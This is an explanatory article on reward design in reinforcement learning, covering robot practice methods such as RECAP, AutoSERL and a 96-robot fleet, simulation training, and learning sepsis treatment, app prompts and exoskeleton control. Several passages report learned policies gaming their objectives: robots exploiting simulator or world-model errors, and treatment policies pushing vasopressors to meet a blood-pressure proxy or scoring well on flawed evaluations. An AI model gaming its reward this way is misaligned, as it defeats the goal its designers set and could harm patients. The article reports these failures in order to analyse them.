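The robot needs far fewer attempts if it starts with some skill. In 300 attempts, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time produces about 3 successes to learn from, while one that succeeds 60% of the time produces about 180. This is a good reason to begin physical training with human demonstrations, although someone has to provide them.

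### RECAP: practice after demonstrations

The company Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP in November 2025, a method for improving vision-language-action models through practice. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) used it to train two-armed robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. The reward is the step penalty plus a large penalty for failure.

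These attempts take 5 to 15 minutes, and the robot acts 50 times a second, so a five-minute attempt contains 15,000 actions. A single label at the end doesn't show which of them mattered. Physical Intelligence's 2025 announcement gives the example of a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled coffee holder, into an espresso machine. The mistake may have been picking up the portafilter at the wrong angle much earlier.

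RECAP deals with this in four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator may also take over to correct mistakes.
2. A value function learns to predict the return from each moment. For an attempt that is going to succeed, this is minus the number of steps left.
3. The system compares these predictions before and after each short stretch of actions, to see whether the robot did better or worse than expected.
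4. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with an extra input that marks each one as positive or negative.

Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain when the robot reaches for the portafilter. Fifty steps later, after a good grasp, it predicts 230. The robot took 50 steps but shortened the remaining task by 70, so it is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. After a bad grasp, the prediction might be 290, which puts the robot 40 steps behind. The grasp can then get a negative score even though the failure comes much later.

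An action gets a positive mark if this difference is above a threshold for the task. After training, the robot always runs with the input set to positive, so it chooses the kind of action that turned out better than predicted. Human corrections always get a positive mark, even though operators don't always make the best move.

The amount of practice varied between tasks:

| Task | Attempts in each round | Result after two rounds |
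|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour |
| Assembling boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | About 90% success at folding and at labelling the box |
| Folding a T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The third task tested whether practice could remove one particular mistake. Every attempt began with the shirt in a position that often made the earlier policy fail.

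Amin and colleagues compared the final policies with versions that had learned each task only from demonstrations. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Practice without corrections helped. When Amin and colleagues trained a policy for T-shirts and shorts on only the demonstrations and corrections, it did worse. How the policy learned from the practice data also mattered, since two standard learning methods did much worse with the same data.

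### What the simple reward rests on

RECAP's reward takes three lines to write, but the model it starts from had already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to provide even 20,000 hours. The company trains this general model once and can reuse it for many tasks. A laboratory without such a model would have to obtain one or let its robot practice for much longer.

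The practice itself also took a lot of robot time. Attempts at the box task were limited to ten minutes each. If they lasted five to ten minutes, the 960 attempts in one round took 80 to 160 robot hours, not counting resets. Several robots can share these hours, but each attempt still needs its own label and reset.

Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't fully autonomous, because people still label the attempts, correct the robot and reset the scene. The robot also explores only through randomness in its policy and human corrections. RECAP is strong evidence that a goal-only reward can improve a capable robot on difficult physical tasks, but it doesn't show that such a reward could teach an untrained robot to make espresso.

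### Learning with a person at the controls

SERL and its successor HIL-SERL train a smaller policy for one task directly on the robot. Both use a yes-or-no reward and start from a few demonstrations. HIL-SERL, the method from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, adds an operator who watches the robot and takes over when it gets stuck or moves somewhere unsafe.

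The operator's corrections bring the robot to places from which it can succeed, so it receives the reward much more often. They also get extra weight in training. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system keeps one store of everything that happens during practice and another of human examples. Each training batch takes half its data from each store, so the human examples make up half the batch even when the operator rarely intervenes.

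In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared HIL-SERL with AutoSERL, their method for automating the corrections, on six tasks of their own. SERL and HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations, and AutoSERL with one.

| Task | HIL-SERL: minutes to 50 successes in 50 | AutoSERL: minutes to 50 successes in 50 | SERL: successes in 50 after AutoSERL's training time |
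|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 48 | 33 | 0 |
| Hanging up correction tape | 60 | 25 | 6 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| Pulling a drawer open with a hook | 45 | 45 | 0 |

SERL and HIL-SERL used the same demonstrations, so the poor results in the last column suggest that the corrections made most of the difference. But the objects always started in the same positions, and the arm started only 10 to 20 centimetres from its target. A robot that has to find a plug on a cluttered desk has much more to learn.

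### Replacing the operator with one demonstration

AutoSERL uses the path of its one demonstration to decide when to correct the robot. It compares the robot's position with a section of the path that moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the robot is more than 2 centimetres from that section, the system guides it back to within 5 millimetres. It doesn't correct the robot if the nearest point lies behind it, because going back would undo progress.

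A second rule handles jams against the object. If the robot's position along the path has barely changed in 20 steps, the system moves it back to a safe point and replays the part of the demonstration that makes contact. The corrections stop permanently once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than 10 of them.

All these rules matter. Without the second rule, AutoSERL did worse than plain SERL, because the first could guide the robot into positions where it got stuck. Without the stopping rule, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined as corrections continued.

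The robot can improve on the demonstration because the reward depends only on the result, and discounting makes faster success worth more. Liu, Yu and colleagues deliberately gave a slow demonstration of inserting the power plug, which took 99 steps, and the trained policy took 54.

AutoSERL has been tested only on tasks where a robot brings one held object to one target, and a person still labelled the successes. A single path also doesn't cover how to recover from very different kinds of failure, such as dropping the plug behind the socket.

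### Learning when to step in

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to detect when practice has stopped being useful. The model predicts how close the robot is to success, on a scale from 0 to 1, and intervenes when this prediction stops rising for several steps. A single drop in the prediction doesn't trigger an intervention, since a robot may have to let go of an object to get a better grip.

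The measure of risk adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate, then multiplies the total by the progress still needed. Suppose the prediction should rise by 0.02 per step but stays the same for five steps. The total shortfall is 0.1. If the prediction is stuck at 0.3, the risk is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If it is stuck at 0.9, the risk is only 0.01, so the system is less likely to interrupt a robot that has nearly finished. (The full formula gives older steps less weight.)

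When the risk is high, the system searches a memory of past interventions for a similar situation. It finds a better position that the robot reached later in that attempt, and a separate policy steers the robot towards a similar one.

The training labels follow the same rule for every task, so nobody has to write a progress score for each one. In a successful attempt, the labels rise evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and in a failed attempt they stay at 0. The rule is crude, because real progress is rarely even, but the labels only need to be good enough to show when the robot is stuck.

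Deng and colleagues tested the system on five physical tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. People controlled the robot for 34.3% of the training steps with HIL-SERL alone and 14.6% with UniIntervene, a reduction of 57%. The average success rate rose from 81% to 88%. Each task had only 20 test attempts, so the difference in success could be due to chance, but the reduction in interventions was large on every task.

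The memory consists of earlier episodes with interventions, and the 14.6% doesn't seem to include the work of collecting them. The system is also less reliable when a failure is unlike anything in the memory.

### Getting more from each correction

BEE reduces the operator's work by using corrections more selectively. A vision-language-action model proposes each movement, and a small policy adjusts it. Another network learns how people correct these proposals and how consistent their corrections are in each direction of movement. The small policy must stay close to the corrections in directions where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary.

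Each deviation from the predicted correction is squared and divided by the variance of people's corrections in that joint. If corrections have a standard deviation of 1 degree in one joint and 3 degrees in another, a 3-degree deviation counts as 9 in the first and 1 in the second. Zhao and colleagues found a difference of about this size between the most and least consistent joints when people corrected a robot plugging in a phone charger.

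One experiment compared BEE with RLT, an earlier method that treats corrections as movements to copy. Both methods started from the same model and had the same amount of robot data, including about 20 episodes of human corrections.

| Task | Success before practice | RLT: success | RLT: steps under human control | BEE: success | BEE: steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90% | 58% | 22.5% | 100% | 12.2% |
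| Hanging up a bag of snacks | 0% | 22% | 62.1% | 85% | 17.0% |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 37% | 73% | 85.3% | 90% | 65.3% |

The snack result is the most impressive because the starting model never succeeded at that task. On the other two tasks, the success rates cover only the final, delicate phase. RLT also reached 97% on the phone task, so BEE's main advantage there was needing only about a third as much data.

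A dense reward doesn't guarantee that a robot can practise alone. The cloth task was the only physical task with a dense reward, based on how well the cloth lined up with the frame in the camera image, and people still controlled the robot for almost two-thirds of the training steps.

The share of steps under human control also understates the effort of supervision. An operator who controls the robot for 12% of the steps may have to watch all of them to know when to take over. Cutting that share to 6% would make the work less tiring, but the operator could do other work only if the robot could be left alone or could call for help.

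### Ninety-six robots sharing experience

In October 2026, Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI published an experiment in which 96 physical robots improved a shared policy. The tasks were arranging flowers, folding clothes, charging a phone, assembling a stool and packing a phone in its box. During this stage, people only labelled each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene, without giving demonstrations or corrections, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026).

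According to 紫牛新闻's *机器人不用人教了，96台“教学相长”把活干成？* (2026), a Chinese news report, packing a phone takes more than three minutes and over 4,000 actions, but yields only one success-or-failure label. The system learns more from that label by comparing robots. When one fails, the system stores the camera images and joint angles from the few seconds before the failure. It then searches the successful attempts for similar moments and trains the shared policy to favour what those robots did next.

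This differs from RECAP because the policy learns by imitating selected actions from successful attempts. But if no robot has ever got past a difficult step, the policy has no successful attempt at that step to imitate.

Training with 96 robots raised the success rate at packing a phone from 79.2% to 98.3%, or 2 failures in 120 attempts. With 16 robots and the same training time, the rate reached 86.7%, or 16 failures in 120 attempts. Across all five tasks, two robots that had taken no part in the training failed in 15 of 600 attempts. On each task, they did better than the average of six experienced people controlling a robot remotely.

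Using more robots saves calendar time but doesn't reduce the work per attempt. The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts. At three minutes each, these would take about 490 robot hours, or about five hours if all the robots worked at once. If people spent just 10 seconds labelling and resetting for each attempt, they would still work for about 27 hours in total.

The experiment also gives a rare measure of how often robots break down during practice. There were 30 faults on 22 of the robots, or about one fault for every 330 attempts. The other robots kept working while someone dealt with a fault, so faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. A laboratory with a single robot would have to stop training each time.

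*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), the team's paper, reports that the policy first trained on human demonstrations and then on human corrections to several robots, although some news coverage suggested it had learned without human teachers. The experiment shows that, after this training, a large group of robots can improve a good deal from success labels alone.

### The case for practising in simulation

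In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder argues that robots should do their trial and error in simulation. He expects robot learning to follow the path of language models, which first imitate large amounts of human data and then practise in software environments. He thinks people can't keep correcting robots on every new task until the robots are reliable. He is confident that the best approach will be to simulate the real scene, let the robot practise there and then return it to the real world.

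The comparison with language models is helpful but imperfect, because a robot that threads a simulated nut is practising on an approximation of the real task. A language model that practises mathematics in software is doing the real task, since a correct proof is correct anywhere.

Small differences between simulation and reality can greatly affect how well a robot performs. *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance* (Hughes, 2026) tested a simulation-trained policy for picking up objects. When the real table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, the robot lifted the object in only 36.7% of attempts, and 53.3% of attempts triggered a safety stop. A flexible gripper raised the success rate to 63.3% and cut safety stops to 16.7%, with no further training. Changing the hardware can therefore be easier than making the simulation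 more exact.

A simulator also takes work to build. According to Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, it needs physics, task definitions, resets, reward code and a way to run many copies at once. Properties such as mass and friction have to be close to the real ones. And simulation doesn't always remove the need for human guidance. In *From Simulation to Reality*, a thesis on tools for simulated training, robot hands could learn to play the piano from sheet music once experts had marked which finger should play each note.

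Much of this work may soon take less effort. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns one physical task into many simulated versions, though the company has an obvious interest in promoting it. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research in which coding agents build the simulation and write the rewards for tasks such as dropping a syringe into a disposal box. O'Shei is concerned that the robot then learns to exploit the simulator's assumptions, and that detecting this still requires a real robot.

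*World-Gymnast* explores a third option, in which the robot practises inside a model that has learned from real videos how scenes respond to a robot's actions. This avoids programming the physics by hand, but the model's predictions can still be wrong, and a robot trained to maximise reward may learn to exploit the errors.

### Which kind of practice costs less

Simulation takes a lot of effort to set up but very little for each attempt, while physical practice is the other way round. The better choice therefore depends largely on how many attempts the robot needs. The *AlphaNIST* policy for fitting 20 parts needed 52 billion steps, which only a simulator can provide. Liu, Yu and colleagues' arm learned to insert one plug in eight minutes of physical training, probably less time than it would take to measure the plug and socket for a simulator.

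Laundry and flowing coffee are harder to simulate than nuts and gears, and the RECAP robots learned to handle them through physical practice. Vedder may still be right about these tasks if simulators improve enough, but the strongest results so far come from real robots.

Training in simulation and practice on the physical robot also work well together. In *A Balanced Data Diet*, a policy trained in simulation threaded a real nut in 18 of 48 attempts. That success rate is too low for a factory, but high enough for a goal-only reward to be informative when the robot practices on real hardware.

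Even a policy trained entirely in simulation needs physical tests before anyone can rely on it. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. For a task that takes three minutes, that is 15 hours of robot time, plus 300 resets.

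## What limits trial and error with people

Some learning systems act on people, for example by choosing a patient's drug dose, deciding when to send a health reminder, or controlling the motors of a powered leg. Every attempt affects a person, and most of the methods that make a goal-only reward workable for robots are unavailable.

A robot that fails to insert a plug can try again thousands of times from the same position, but a patient who reacts badly to a drug doesn't return to their earlier condition. Researchers also can't observe the same patient with and without the drug at the same time, so they have to compare groups of different people. One person can try two treatments in turn if the illness is stable and the effects wear off quickly, but this doesn't work for a life-threatening infection.

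Exploration is also much harder with people. An untrained robot arm can move at random, but random drug doses would injure people. Experimenters can randomize only among options that are reasonable to offer, and they usually need an ethics board's approval and the participants' consent. Zhao (2026) notes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that a phone app can often vary its messages at random, but that doing the same with a high-risk treatment would be unethical.

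People also change during an experiment. Patients recover or get worse for reasons unrelated to the treatment, and someone who responds to a reminder in the first week may ignore it by the tenth.

### Nine hundred people for five percentage points

Suppose the standard treatment succeeds for 80% of patients and a new one for 85%. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference by about 5.4 percentage points, more than the 5-point improvement.

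Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the typical chance error (1.96 for the first standard plus 0.84 for the second). The number of people needed in each group is then

n = 2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

Comparing just two treatments this way takes 1,800 people, while a learning algorithm may try thousands of policies. Smaller improvements take far more people to detect. A trial would need nearly 25,000 people per group to detect a fall in deaths from 20% to 19%.

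A yes-or-no outcome gives little information about each person. If researchers instead measure something on a scale, such as blood pressure, and the treatment shifts it by half a standard deviation, 63 people per group are enough to detect the change. The measurement may also be available within hours instead of months. Designers therefore have a strong reason to use earlier, denser signals.

### What earlier signals can distort

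In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn about rewarding an algorithm for reaching a blood pressure target. The algorithm could give excessive doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and cause lasting harm. This could happen because the reward is the same whether the patient is recovering or the drug is keeping their blood pressure up.

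Other signals have similar problems. Zhao notes that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and that rewarding adherence to treatment ignores whether the treatment helps. Designers can combine several signals, but then they have to choose how to weight them. Zhao argues that if a small change in the weights produces a very different policy, there is a problem with the reward, and the study hasn't found the best treatment.

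Researchers have tried denser rewards for sepsis, a severe infection that causes organ failure. *TECM* (2025) turns a standard organ-failure score, SOFA, into a continuous measure. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) combines factors linked to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. Both draw on medical knowledge, but a short-term measure may be only weakly related to survival. A denser reward can therefore speed up learning without showing that the learned treatment saves lives.

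### Learning sepsis treatment from hospital records

An algorithm can also learn from records of past patients, so that nobody receives a treatment just so the algorithm can explore. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, learned to choose sepsis treatments this way from about 17,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. For every four-hour period, it chose one of five dose levels for intravenous fluids and one of five for vasopressors, which gave 25 possible combinations. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died, with no reward before that.

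On records from 128 other hospitals, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. But the AI Clinician treated none of those patients, so the 84.5 depends on a method for estimating its policy's value from the results of the doctors' decisions.

The usual method weights each patient's record. For each decision, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment by the probability that the doctors would. The weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose the new policy would always have made the recorded choice, while the doctors had a 50% chance of making it at each of ten decisions. The weight is then 2¹⁰, so this patient counts as much as 1,024 patients with a weight of 1. If the new policy would never have made one of the recorded choices, the weight is 0.

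Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested this on a similar sepsis problem, with a reward only for survival or death and an average of 13 decisions per patient. If each of a doctor's decisions had an independent 70% chance of matching the new policy, all 13 would match for about 1% of patients, or 37 in a test group of 3,855. The actual number was also only a few dozen, according to the 2019 guidelines.

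With so few informative records, the conclusions depended on the estimation method. The learned policy outperformed the doctors by one estimate, but not by another that relied less on a model of the patients. The model's predictions were too optimistic. With the study's reward and discount factor, the doctors' decisions were worth about 30, and saving every patient would be worth about 50. For a prediction of 70 to be correct, every patient would have to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

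The learned policy also depends on how the algorithm summarises patients. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a policy from them. When they repeated this with the same records and reward but different random starting points for the sorting, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

### Treatments that nobody tried

Some of the learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors almost always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. The algorithm had learned that aggressive treatment often ends in death, but it had no examples of very sick patients who went untreated. It therefore rated the unknown option above the one with known poor results. A robot could discover this mistake by trying the unknown option, but trying it on a patient would mean withholding treatment from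 someone who may die.

*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that the evaluation can make this mistake look like progress. Suppose 95% of 800 moderately ill patients and 50% of 200 critically ill patients survive, for an overall rate of 86%. A new policy treats the first group as the doctors did but leaves the second untreated. Because the doctors treated nearly all the critically ill patients, those patients' records get weights close to 0 and barely count in the average. The estimated survival rate rises to about 95%, even though the policy would probably kill people.

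The AI Clinician's developers reduced this risk by leaving out options that doctors had rarely used, which makes the policy safer but limits what it can discover. Gottesman and colleagues conclude in their guidelines that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice, not for finding new treatments.

Even a common treatment can be hard to judge, because doctors choose it based on the patient's condition. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% among 1,000 very sick patients and from 10% to 8% among 1,000 others. Doctors give it to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Of the patients who receive the drug, 36.8% die, compared with 14% of those who don't. The drug therefore seems to more than double the death rate, even though it lowers the rate in both groups.

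Researchers can correct for this if the records show how sick each patient was. But a doctor may have acted on something nobody wrote down, such as how the patient looked. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI tools for sepsis, cites such unrecorded judgement as one reason to treat most algorithms' recommendations as hypotheses to test, not prescriptions.

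### From a good score to a safe treatment

The AI Clinician's developers answered an early critique with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). Other researchers later rebuilt the system and found that it predicted some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving large doses of vasopressors. Some of the developers also worked on a safety assessment, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which defined four hazards in sepsis treatment. Defining such hazards seems a useful addition to an average score, which can hide a rare but dangerous recommendation.

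Policies are still hard to evaluate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) couldn't test its policy on live patients, so one of its measures is how often the policy agrees with doctors. This helps catch strange recommendations, but a policy that always agreed with doctors would offer nothing new. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that a policy can also score well by imitating patterns in the records that had no therapeutic purpose.

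A policy may also fail outside the setting where it was learned. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, describes a study of whether the AI Clinician could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment. The system would have had to recommend doses without much of the information it was trained to use.

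Zhao advises treating a good score on old records as an early result, then gathering stronger evidence in stages. Researchers first vary their assumptions to see whether the policy still looks good, and test it on records from other hospitals. They can then have it make recommendations without influencing care. If it still looks safe, a few doctors can use it as advice, and a controlled trial can test whether patients do better. The trial still needs hundreds or thousands of people, but only for one promising policy instead of every policy the algorithm considers.

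### Reminders to brush

Experiments are easier when mistakes do little harm. Oralytics is a phone app that works with an electric toothbrush and decides twice a day whether to send an encouraging prompt. It aims to prevent dental disease, but dental disease develops far too slowly to serve as a reward in a 70-day trial. The team therefore used brushing quality instead, defined as seconds of brushing minus seconds of pressing too hard, with a maximum of 180.

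Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, subtracted a cost from this score when the app sent a prompt to someone who had already received many. These are the costs they planned to use, based on the past week, with recent days counting more:

| Share of decision times with a prompt | Average brushing quality up to 111 | Average brushing quality above 111 |
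|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 80% | 0 | 100 |
| Above 80% | 100 | 200 |

Suppose someone who usually brushes well has received prompts 60% of the time. The app sends another, and they brush for 130 seconds, pressing too hard for 10 of them, so their brushing quality is 120. The algorithm's reward is 20, but it would have been 120 for the same brushing without the prompt.

The team added the penalty for prompts because the algorithm considers only the immediate result of each one. They assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse, so rewarding brushing quality alone would do little to limit prompts. But people who get too many prompts can become annoyed and start to ignore them. A more complex algorithm could in principle learn this from experience, but the team didn't expect to have enough data, so the penalty makes up for the small number of trials rather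 than for an unclear goal.

In simulation, the version without a penalty did worst, whether too many prompts slightly weakened the simulated people's responses or eliminated them. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the simulated people became less responsive at the same thresholds that triggered the penalty, so the simulation couldn't test whether those thresholds suit real people. The team also had to assume how much a prompt would help, because it based the simulation on 13 people who had never received prompts.

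*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that enrolled 79 people and ran from September 2023 to July 2024. The algorithm made 140 decisions per person, or about 11,000 in total. A robot arm that acts 25 times a second makes that many in under eight minutes. To learn from so little data, the algorithm pooled everyone's results and used one policy for all of them.

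Registration also rules out the way robotics teams usually design a reward, which is to watch a bad run, change a weight and start again. The Oralytics team had to register its algorithm before the trial and avoid improvised changes, so that other researchers would know exactly what participants had received. It planned even for technical failures. When the server went down, for example, each phone followed the last schedule it had received.

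To check whether the algorithm had learned anything, the team simulated the trial 500 times for each of several situations, as if prompts had no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm seems to have learned that an evening prompt helps someone who has been brushing poorly, has received few prompts and didn't open the app the day before. An apparent benefit in the morning, for poor brushers who had received more prompts, could easily have been chance.

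Many prompts also came at the wrong time. The app used brushing times that participants had reported at the start, but their routines changed. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* that in 47.6% of the 1,808 half-day periods with both a prompt and a brushing session, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. If about half of the prompts come too late to help, their average effect roughly halves, and detecting it takes about four times as much data. A better reward wouldn't fix the timing. The team is now running a randomised trial in which the app keeps updating its estimate of when each person will brush.

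### Learning to help someone walk

A hip exoskeleton is a wearable machine whose motors help move the legs. A goal-only reward for reaching a destination would be almost useless for an able-bodied wearer, who would get there however well or badly the machine helped, or without its help. Designers care about how much effort the machine saves. Methods that measure this while a person walks can take more than 30 minutes per wearer. If each setting takes two minutes to measure, a 30-minute session can compare only 15 settings, and the wearer may be more tired by the last one.

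Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, avoided these sessions by simulating both the wearer and the machine. Their virtual person had 208 muscles and learned to walk, run and climb stairs from ten seconds of recorded movement for each activity. The exoskeleton's controller learned at the same time, and the simulation varied muscle strength and the machine's properties to prepare the controller for different people. Training took just under eight hours on one graphics card.

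The reward was dense, with six weighted terms for muscle work, the machine's energy use, joint positions, pelvis position, balance and smooth assistance. The aim was to reduce the wearer's energy use, but Luo, Jiang and colleagues thought simulating it would be too unreliable because it would require calibrating hundreds of muscles. They rewarded lower muscle effort instead, then measured energy use in real people.

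In tests with eight people per activity, wearing the exoskeleton reduced energy use by an average of 24.3% for walking, 13.1% for running and 15.4% for climbing stairs, compared with not wearing it. Everyone benefited, and the controller needed no tuning for individual wearers. This is a good use of an early signal because the final test measured the outcome that mattered. The test also took only a few minutes of movement per condition, while a test of survival after sepsis takes months.

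However, all the wearers were able-bodied. Luo, Jiang and colleagues say that the controller isn't directly suitable for people with amputations or impaired gaits, because they move very differently. Training a controller for them would require new simulated bodies and different rewards, for example to limit the load on a painful joint. According to the University of Michigan's *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*, the researchers have begun early tests with older adults and people with neurological conditions such as cerebral palsy, and are interested in applying the method to prosthetic limbs. *Learning to suppress tremors* also trains a soft exoskeleton in simulation, so that people with Parkinson's disease aren't exposed to its early mistakes.

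Simulation works well here partly because engineers understand how muscles and joints produce movement. It would be harder to apply to sepsis, where doctors still disagree about the right doses, or to prompts, where nobody has a reliable model of what annoys people.

### What a perfect reward would leave unsolved

Suppose researchers found a test that showed a sepsis patient's exact chance of survival every four hours. Changes in that chance would make an excellent dense reward. An algorithm could learn from part of a patient's record, instead of needing the whole sequence of treatments to match the new policy. If doctors agreed with the policy 70% of the time, the first three decisions would match for about 1,300 of the 3,855 patients in the test group, compared with 37 for all 13 decisions. The reward would also no longer encourage high blood pressure for its own sake. So scarce feedback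 and the distortions from early signals do come from the reward.

But the test could not evaluate treatments that doctors had never given. It also would not show whether a drug helped a patient or the doctor gave it after noticing early signs of recovery. Doctors may also ignore the system's advice or follow it too late, so only a trial in a real hospital could show whether patients benefit. The patients in that trial would still have to consent, and nobody could return them to the start of their illness to try a different treatment.

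Some safety rules shouldn't be part of the reward. Suppose a forbidden drug causes a dangerous reaction in 1% of patients, and the designer sets a penalty of 1,000 for that reaction. The expected penalty is 10, so the algorithm will choose the drug whenever the expected benefit is more than 10. Zhao therefore recommends against relying only on large penalties to enforce absolute clinical prohibitions. The designer can instead remove the drug from the list of available actions.
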